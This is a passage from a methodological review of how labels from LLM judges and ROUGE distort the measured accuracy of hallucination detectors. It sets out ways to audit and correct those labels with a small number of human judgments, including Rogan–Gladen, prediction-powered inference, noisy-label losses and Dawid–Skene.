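| Judge with an optimised prompt | 0.670, 0.718 | 0.912, 0.913 | 0.607, 0.648 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.663, 0.727 | 0.708, 0.685 | 0.620, 0.605 |

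The judge without examples produced the labels in the middle column, so testing it on them would be meaningless. The next detector is the same judge with three examples of its earlier mistakes added to the prompt. Its F1 was 0.929 against the middle-column labels and 0.692 against human labels. The higher score mostly reflects how rarely the examples changed the judge's verdicts.

The accuracy figures reveal how many errors the two versions of the judge share. Let $n$ be the share of labels that are wrong, and $q$ the share of those mislabelled responses that the detector classifies correctly. The wrong labels turn each of those correct classifications into an apparent error, and each real error on a mislabelled response into an apparent success, so

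$$\text{measured accuracy} = \text{true accuracy} + n(1-2q).$$

The judge's labels were wrong on 25.1% of responses, and the measured accuracy of the version with examples rose from 0.738 to 0.930. These figures give $q \approx 0.12$, so the detector repeated about 88% of the labelling judge's mistakes. If the labels were instead flipped at random, $q$ should equal the detector's ordinary accuracy, and the formula predicts a measured accuracy of 0.67, close to the reported 0.656.

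Chen and colleagues conclude that labels from a language model inflate the scores of detectors based on language models. Their results clearly support this only for the two detectors derived from the judge that did the labelling. SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned detector also had a higher F1 on the judge's labels than on human labels, but their accuracy was lower, so the gain may come from the larger number of "bad" labels. F1 tends to rise when more responses are labelled "bad", and the judge labelled about 48% of responses "bad", while people labelled 35% that way. A detector that flagged every response would have an F1 of 0.65 on the judge's labels and 0.52 on the human ones.

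Replacing 15% of the labels with annotators' dissenting votes did less damage than flipping the same share at random. The F1 of the judge with examples fell only to 0.682 with votes from selected annotators, and to 0.636 with randomly chosen dissenting votes. Chen and colleagues suggest that people dissent on borderline responses, which detectors also often get wrong. The accuracy formula fits this explanation, with $q$ at about 0.57 and 0.68, both below the detector's overall accuracy of 0.74.

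### Overlap labels compared with a judge's labels

*The Illusion of Progress* measures how much published detector scores depend on ROUGE. Janiak and colleagues collected answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open (questions typed into Google), TriviaQA and SQuAD. They labelled each answer twice, once by counting it as bad if its ROUGE-L score was below 0.3, and once by having GPT-4o mini compare it with the reference answer.

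They tested six detectors, none of which learns from labels, so changing the labels affects only the measured score. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own answer. Length-normalised entropy estimates the model's uncertainty from ten sampled answers, adjusted for length, and semantic entropy first groups those samples by meaning. Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet measure how widely the model's activations spread, Eigenscore across several samples and LogDet within a single answer. They also tried using only the answer's length. The table gives average AUROCs over the three question sets, first with ROUGE labels and then with the judge's.

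| Detector | Llama's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 → 0.725 | 0.737 → 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 → 0.617 | 0.679 → 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 → 0.760 | 0.782 → 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 → 0.686 | 0.817 → 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 → 0.638 | 0.765 → 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 → 0.520 | 0.678 → 0.544 |
| Answer length | 0.790 → 0.643 | 0.908 → 0.644 |

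With ROUGE labels, answer length outperformed all six detectors on both models' answers. We would expect this, because the ROUGE rule rejects every correct answer of more than five words when the reference is a single word. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, length had an AUROC of 0.934 with ROUGE labels and 0.634 with the judge's labels.

The paper's headline figure, a drop of "up to 45.9%", is for perplexity on the same answers. Perplexity's AUROC was 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with the judge's labels. The difference of 0.268 is 45.9% of the lower value but 31% of the original value, which is the usual base for a drop. Another table in the paper divides by the original value, so the average fall for eRank on Llama's answers appears as both 20.2% and 16.7%. Percentage drops in AUROC are also hard to interpret because guessing already scores 0.5. Perplexity's advantage over guessing fell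 by about three-quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

AUROC was higher with the judge's labels in 8 of the 36 comparisons (six detectors, two models and three question sets). The paper's conclusion that performance drops steeply "across all methods" is therefore too strong, especially for Llama, where the average AUROC rose for three of the six detectors.

Independent errors in the ROUGE labels can't explain the large falls in AUROC. ROUGE labelled 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers correct, and the judge labelled 39.0% correct. If the judge was right, at least a third of ROUGE's "bad" labels were wrong. Independent errors at that rate would have lowered perplexity's AUROC from 0.584 with the judge's labels to 0.56 or less, but it was 0.852 with ROUGE's. ROUGE's errors must therefore be related to perplexity, probably because both depend on answer length.

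It is less clear how perplexity relates to the ROUGE labels. For Mistral, the paper reports a correlation of −0.42 between perplexity and length, so long answers tended to have low perplexity, and a perplexity detector should rate them as good. But ROUGE labels long answers bad, so perplexity should have scored poorly. None of the paper's AUROCs is below 0.50, even among detectors close to chance, so the team may have reversed a detector's scores wherever this gave a better result. In that case, perplexity's AUROC of 0.852 could mean that the answers with the lowest perplexity tended to be the ones ROUGE labelled bad.

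Length can easily affect ROUGE-based results. Janiak and colleagues lengthened Mistral's answers by repeating the sentences, which added no new facts. On NQ-Open, the measured AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four.

The choice of labels mattered less when the prompt included five example questions with very short answers. For Llama, every detector's average with ROUGE labels was within about 0.03 of its average with the judge's labels. For Mistral, large gaps remained, such as 0.83 versus 0.70 for eRank. A detector's advantage under ROUGE labels may therefore disappear when the model answers in the same format as the reference.

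### Are the judge's labels closer to the truth?

The evidence for trusting the lower scores comes from the 200 hand-labelled Mistral answers to NQ-Open questions mentioned earlier. The three annotators agreed well on these answers (kappa 0.80). The results for detecting bad answers were as follows.

| Labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.832 |
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.565 |

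In this table, ROUGE caught as many bad answers as the judge did, but about 60% of the answers it labelled bad were good. The large gap between the two accuracy figures for Mistral also points to good answers wrongly labelled bad. The paper's abstract likewise describes ROUGE as having high recall but low precision, although the paper's discussion of the table says the opposite.

The sample over-represents disagreements between ROUGE and the judge, so the 0.401 and 0.736 can't be used as the value of $a$ for the whole dataset. They do show that the judge makes mistakes too, since about a quarter of the answers it labelled bad in this sample were good.

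Answer length still predicted the judge's labels to some extent. When the prompt included examples, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, close to Eigenscore's 0.75 and 0.69. Janiak and colleagues take this as evidence that wrong answers tend to be longer. This is plausible, because a model that has made a mistake may add more false claims to support it. But some of the signal could also come from the judge if it penalises correct details that are missing from the reference, as judges with a faithfulness prompt tended to do in Valjakka and colleagues' study.

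Santilli and colleagues got a different result when they compared eight detectors on four models and four question sets, using seven ways of labelling the answers. Their length baselines were competitive when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings but ranked last when a judge supplied them. Their prompt asked for a single brief sentence, so the answers may have varied less in length. Whether length is a real sign of error probably depends on the model and the prompt.

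### Why the ranking of detectors changes

On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, eRank ranked first of the six detectors with ROUGE labels, and semantic entropy ranked fourth. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy ranked first. Janiak and colleagues, who had adapted eRank as a detector, present it as an example of how ROUGE can mislead developers, because eRank's early promise did not hold up consistently on the judge's labels.

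The detectors' ranking changes because shared errors affect each detector's score differently. A labeller that penalises long answers raises the measured score of a detector that reacts strongly to length, but not the score of one that ignores it. Independent errors would have lowered both scores according to the same formula.

Researchers can choose labels that favour their own method. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much they could gain by counting how often each of 14 detectors ranked in the top three, first using the average over several judges as the standard and then using whichever labelling method favoured that detector most. The rate rose from 12.5% to 44.4% for perplexity, from 12.5% to 50% for a detector based on the least probable token in an answer, and from 31% to 56% for answer length alone. A researcher could get the same effect without cheating, by trying a few thresholds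 and keeping the one that gives sensible results.

A judge's verdicts vary with the model, the prompt and chance, so using one doesn't remove the problem. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that with a single judge, a detector's AUROC can have a standard deviation of up to 0.04. A different judge could easily reverse the ranking of two detectors whose AUROCs differ by 0.02.

### Training and testing on the same kind of label

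Researchers usually label a dataset once and then split it into training and test sets. The split shows whether the detector has memorised examples, but it can't reveal a bias in the labels, because both sets contain it. In the earlier example, the detector trained on the grader's labels scored 0.74 on new answers labelled by that grader, although its true AUROC was 0.60. The detector that used only the clue was better, but it scored only 0.65 against the grader's labels. The worse detector would still rank higher with more data or different splits.

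*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) acknowledges this risk for its own detectors, which were trained on labels from GPT-5 mini. A probe could learn the tendencies of this automatic judge, and the reported scores measure agreement with its labels. Labelling their own models' responses by hand was too expensive, so the researchers checked the judge on 1,853 TruthfulQA answers that already had human labels. It agreed with 95.3% of those labels and missed fewer than 1% of the wrong answers, but it marked 8.5% of the correct answers as wrong, typically ones that were hedged or incompletely phrased.

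That pattern matters even though overall agreement is high, because a probe can improve its measured score by flagging hedges if the judge treats hedged answers the same way in the training and test data. The check also doesn't cover the labels for LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. GPT-5 mini labelled those answers from its own knowledge, without reference answers or search results.

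Human test labels would expose a judge's bias, unless people make the same mistakes. But wrong human labels can also make a good detector look worse than it is. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people rechecked summaries where a dataset's labels conflicted with the verdict of GPT or Gemini. They decided that the summary contained a hallucination in 83% of the conflicts from one dataset and 73% from another, and the models' measured accuracy rose with the corrected labels. This method favours the models, because rechecking a label that both disagreed with could only raise their scores. Nobody rechecked the labels that both models agreed with, so any mistake they shared with the original annotators still counts as a correct verdict.

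## How can labels be checked and corrected with few human judgments?

A few hundred human labels are enough to estimate how often an automatic labeller errs and in which direction. Researchers can use these error rates to correct the estimated share of bad responses and, less reliably, a detector's training. The usual training corrections fail when errors depend on the response, for example when a judge rejects correct answers because they add details.

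### Designing an audit

An audit needs a written criterion that settles borderline cases in advance. Valjakka and colleagues gave their annotators instructions with worked examples of such cases, including a correct answer with a false date added and a reply of "I am not sure". Annotators could use an AI tool to check details but couldn't base a label on it alone.

The researcher then groups the responses by recorded label and type, such as short and long answers, and samples at random within each group, because a simple random sample might contain very few of the rarer kinds. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) sampled this way in *BenchMarker* to test a program that uses language models to find flaws in multiple-choice questions. From each of 12 datasets, they took up to ten questions that GPT-5 had flagged and up to ten that it had passed.

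Two people should label each sampled response without seeing the recorded label or each other's, and a third should settle disagreements. One person isn't enough for a precise audit, since Valjakka and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on almost 10% of the answers they both labelled.

Suppose a judge has labelled 10,000 responses, and people check 150 from each class.

| Judge's label | Responses | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated wrong labels |
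|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2,000 | 150 | 30 (20%) | 400 |
| Good | 8,000 | 150 | 6 (4%) | 320 |

The people overturned 36 of 300 labels, or 12%, but the estimate for the whole dataset is 720 of 10,000, or 7.2%, because the audit over-represents "bad" labels. The dataset contains about 1,920 bad responses, of which the judge caught 1,600 and missed 320, so $r_1$ is about 17%. It wrongly flagged about 400 of the 8,080 good ones, so $r_0$ is about 5%. The audit should report both rates, because the overall 7.2% doesn't show that the judge misses about one bad response in six.

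If a share $p$ of $n$ independently drawn labels is wrong, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 300 checked labels and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is 3.4 percentage points either way. Halving it would take 1,200 labels. Estimates for a single group are less certain than you would expect from the total number of checks, because they use only that group's checks. In the example, the 4% error rate among responses labelled good comes from 150 checks and has a margin of 3.1 points, so the judge may have missed anywhere from about 70 to 570 bad responses. A researcher who is mainly worried about missed bad responses should use more of the checks on responses labelled good.

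The formula also treats responses as independent, but answers to the same question are not. Valjakka and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole questions, and obtained a 95% interval of 0.73 to 0.88 for the kappa between their annotators.

### Correcting the share of bad responses

Let $s$ be the judge's sensitivity, another name for its recall, and $c$ its specificity, the share of good responses that it passes. In the earlier notation, $s = 1 - r_1$ and $c = 1 - r_0$. If a share $\pi$ of responses is really bad, the judge flags a share

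$$f = s\,\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 flags 40% of responses, the true share is (0.4 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.2/0.7, or 28.6%, so the judge's mistakes account for more than a quarter of the flagged share.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to language model judges and gives an interval that accounts for uncertainty in $f$, $s$ and $c$. The denominator, known as Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies sampling error, so the corrected figure can be less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

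Lee and colleagues worked out that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85 for the correction to beat using the same number of human labels directly. The threshold is higher if bad responses are much rarer or much more common than good ones. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two models' answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

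### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the human labels to measure the judge's average error, then subtracts it from the judge's estimate. Suppose the judge flags 40% of the responses in a large dataset as bad. In a random sample of 300, it flags 41% and people label 29% bad, so it overestimates by 12 points. The PPI estimate for the whole dataset is 40 − 12 = 28%.

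A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight $\lambda$. If $h$ is the share that people label bad in the sample, and $f_{\text{all}}$ and $f_{\text{sample}}$ are the shares that the judge flags in the large dataset and in the sample, the estimate is

$$\hat\pi = h + \lambda\,(f_{\text{all}} - f_{\text{sample}}).$$

PPI++ is the same as ordinary PPI when $\lambda = 1$ and uses only the human labels when $\lambda = 0$. The researcher chooses the $\lambda$ that gives the smallest variance, and this $\lambda$ is close to 0 when the judge is poor. With enough data, PPI++ is therefore never less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

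The table gives 95% margins of error for the judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8, assuming 10,000 judge labels and 300 randomly chosen human labels. The variance formulas come from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Estimated share of bad responses |
|---|---|
| 300 human labels alone | 28.6% ± 5.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 28.6% ± 6.2 |
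| PPI | 28.6% ± 4.6 |
| PPI++ | 28.6% ± 3.9 |

Matching PPI++ without the judge would take about 500 human labels. The saving is useful, but much smaller than one might expect from 10,000 judge labels.

A weak judge barely reduces the number of human labels needed. Chen, Lu and colleagues estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models on Chatbot Arena, using human labels for a random 10% of 414 to 494 comparisons. The judges' estimated $J$ was between 0.14 and 0.46. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, 90% intervals based only on the judge's labels never contained the true rate in 1,000 random splits. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. But the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges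 seem to have added nothing.

PPI is especially useful here because it works no matter what the judge's errors depend on. If the judge rejects long answers, the random sample contains its share of wrongly rejected long answers, and the subtraction removes their effect on the total. Rogan–Gladen also works in this case if the researcher measures sensitivity and specificity on a random sample of the same data.

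Reusing old human labels on new data can give wrong estimates. Suppose the same judge grades a better model that gives bad responses only 10% of the time, and flags 27% of all its responses. Rogan–Gladen correctly estimates (0.27 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7 = 10%, while PPI subtracts the old overestimate of 11.4 points and gives 15.6%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason. But if the new model also writes longer answers, and the judge's specificity on them is only 0.7, the judge flags 36% and Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates gives 23%.

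*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers ($J$ = 0.09) than Qwen's ($J$ = 0.38), and its raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Rogan–Gladen with one set of error rates for both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model got the direction right but put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, and its interval also excluded the true difference.

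Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. A large difference rules out using the same error rates for both models, but sharing them can still be unsafe when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the difference in $J$ could have been zero, yet correcting with shared error rates still produced a clear gap between two models that were almost equally accurate.

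PPI can also correct a detector's measured accuracy. If people label a random part of the test set, the researcher can use that part to measure how much the judge's labels inflate the accuracy, then subtract that amount from the accuracy measured on the whole set. This works even when the detector shares the judge's mistakes, as the judge with three examples did on TRIVIA+. Inverting the AUROC formula of Menon and colleagues doesn't work in that case.

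### Correcting the training

Correcting a total doesn't identify which labels are wrong, and a detector learns from individual labels. The adjusted loss of Natarajan and colleagues avoids having to find them. Let $L_{\text{bad}}$ and $L_{\text{good}}$ be the penalties that a prediction would receive under each label. The researcher replaces them with

$$L'_{\text{bad}} = \frac{(1-r_0)L_{\text{bad}} - r_1 L_{\text{good}}}{1-r_1-r_0}, \qquad L'_{\text{good}} = \frac{(1-r_1)L_{\text{good}} - r_0 L_{\text{bad}}}{1-r_1-r_0}.$$

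For example, suppose a judge has $r_1 = 0.1$ and $r_0 = 0.2$, and the detector gives a bad response a 0.9 probability of being bad. The usual logarithmic penalty is 0.105 if the label is "bad" and 2.303 if it is "good". The adjusted penalties are −0.209 and 2.930. The judge labels bad responses "bad" 90% of the time, so the average adjusted penalty is 0.9 × (−0.209) + 0.1 × 2.930 = 0.105, equal to the usual penalty for the correct label.

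This works only if the errors are random within each class. The earlier grader that wrongly rejects 300 elaborated correct answers breaks this condition. A detector trained with that grader's overall $r_0$ of 0.3 would rate elaborated answers without the error clue as 60% likely to be bad, and terse answers with the clue as 57% likely. The true figures are 30% and 70%, so the detector still ranks these two groups in the wrong order, and the AUROC stays at 0.60.

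Using separate error rates, with $r_0 = 0.6$ for elaborated answers and 0 for terse ones, would return the estimates to 70% and 30% in both groups. This is the main reason to stratify an audit by response type, although stratifying helps only with types that the researcher thought to separate.

Confident learning is a method for finding labels that are probably wrong. The researcher trains a classifier on part of the data and predicts the rest, then repeats this with different parts until every response has a prediction from a model that didn't train on it. The threshold for each class is the average predicted probability of that class among responses with its label. If a response is labelled "good" but its predicted probability of being "bad" exceeds the threshold for "bad", the method marks the label as a probable error, and the researcher removes the response or rechecks its label.

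Confident learning relies on the classifier not having learned the labeller's mistakes. Suppose the 300 wrong labels in the example fell at random on correct answers, and the classifier used the imperfect clue. Confident learning would mark 720 of the 2,000 labels as suspicious, including 210 of the 300 wrong ones. With the grader that penalises elaboration, it would mark 210 labels, all of them correct, and miss all 300 wrong ones, because the classifier also predicts that elaborated answers are bad. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that rule-based errors are harder to spot from a model's loss than random flips.

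Dawid–Skene estimation uses several labels for each response, none of which has to be known to be correct. It starts with the majority vote and estimates each labeller's sensitivity and specificity against it. It then uses those estimates to recalculate the probable label of every response, and repeats both steps until the results settle. A vote of "bad" from a labeller with sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$ multiplies the odds that the response is bad by $s/(1-c)$, and a vote of "good" multiplies them by $(1-s)/c$.

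For example, suppose two labellers with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6 vote "bad", and one with 0.95 for both votes "good". Starting from even odds, the odds that the response is bad become 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.053 = 0.12, or an 11% chance, so the response is probably good even though most of the labellers voted "bad".

Chen and colleagues used the Dawid–Skene model to choose annotators for TRIVIA+. In the first round, two people labelled each sentence. Two more joined if the first two disagreed, and another two if there was still no clear majority. The team then used the model's estimates to drop several weak annotators, and three people labelled each sample in the remaining two-thirds of the data.

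The usual form of the method assumes that labellers' errors are independent given the true label. Judges that share a faithfulness prompt can easily violate this assumption. If three judges all reject the same 300 elaborated correct answers and one careful person accepts them, the method will treat those answers as bad and estimate that the person misses 300 of 1,300 bad answers. Adding a fourth judge that makes the same errors would increase the estimated probability of the wrong labels.

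### Keeping only the confident labels

A simpler approach is to keep only the responses on which several judges agree, or on which one judge is confident. Confidence is useful for this only if it is calibrated, meaning verdicts given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained a linear probe on the activations of a judge that compared pairs of responses, to predict whether its verdict was correct. For Llama 70B on questions with a correct answer, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.5 points with the probe, 13.1 when the judge stated its confidence, and 20.2 when confidence came from the agreement of ten sampled verdicts. The probe also did best on JudgeBench, a harder set that it hadn't trained on. On the easier RewardBench it did worst, with a gap of 6.7 points against 4.5 and 4.1 for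 the other two methods, because its confidence estimates were too low.

The training data contained more than 20,000 labelled comparisons, so building a calibrated judge from scratch takes a lot of labelling, though the JudgeBench result suggests that a probe can be reused. Calibration is also an average, so a judge can be right on 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, but on 98% of those for short answers and 60% of those for long ones.

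The larger drawback of filtering is that it removes hard cases. Radharapu and colleagues found that the probe's high-confidence verdicts were more accurate, but there were fewer of them. The judge in the earlier example labels 900 responses to easy questions correctly, 45 of them bad, and marks all 100 responses to hard questions good, though 60 are bad. If a confidence filter keeps every easy response and 20 of the hard ones, 12 of which are bad, the share of wrong labels falls from 6% to 1.3% overall but stays at 60% among the hard responses.

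But the filter has also removed 48 of the 60 bad responses to hard questions. A detector that catches every easy error and no hard ones has a recall of 45/105, or 43%, on the full data. On the filtered data, its recall is 45/57, or 79%, even with perfect human labels, and 100% with the judge's labels.

A filter that discarded uncertain cases would probably discard those with long documents most often. On TRIVIA+, the judge without examples had an F1 of 0.71 on contexts under 1,000 characters and 0.62 on those over 5,000, while the fine-tuned detector's F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.50.

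Sending uncertain responses to people is better than deleting them. Radharapu and colleagues suggest this, and Chen and colleagues did it when annotators disagreed. People should also check a random sample of the confident labels, because judges that make the same mistake will agree on the wrong label. If the budget doesn't cover these checks, the researcher can remove uncertain responses from the training data but should keep them in the test set.

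### Checking supplied wrong answers

Distractors and invented errors need different checks, because their labels may be correct but predictable from the text alone. The most informative check is to compare the detector with a classifier trained only on the response text. For multiple-choice data, a second classifier can be given the options without the question and used to predict the correct one.

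BenchMarker automates part of this checking. Three language models answer from the options alone and guess the missing question. The program reports a shortcut if the majority answer is right but the guessed question is wrong. Checking the guessed question helps separate superficial cues from reasonable inference. GPT-5, which decides whether the questions match, agreed with people fairly well (kappa 0.61). The program can help find faulty questions, but it can't replace the trained classifiers, because prompted models miss cues that classifiers can learn to use.

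The program also checks questions against 19 rules for exam writers, such as having only one right answer and plausible distractors. Every HellaSwag question it checked violated at least two of them. MMLU-Pro's extra distractors made the questions harder, but the program found that some were implausible and others were also correct. Repairs can introduce new flaws, so researchers should repeat all the checks after repairing a dataset. The program also found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online with their answers. A model may have memorised them, so a probe could respond to familiar text instead of truth.

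A classifier given only the length of each answer can easily test whether length predicts the label, but a length difference is hard to remove once the answers are written. In HaluEval, keeping equal numbers of clean and invented answers on each side of a 25-character cutoff would leave only about 1,500 of each, out of 10,000, and closer matching would leave fewer. It is easier to set the same length limits for both classes when writing the answers.

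The same person or model should also write both the true and the false answers, under instructions that differ only in whether the answer should be true. The text-only classifier is still necessary, because the same author may phrase true and false answers differently.

The last check is to test the detector on responses that the studied model generated and people labelled. With 150 bad and 150 good responses, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.05 either way. That is too imprecise to rank detectors with similar scores, but a drop as large as DRIFT's on HaluEval would be easy to see.
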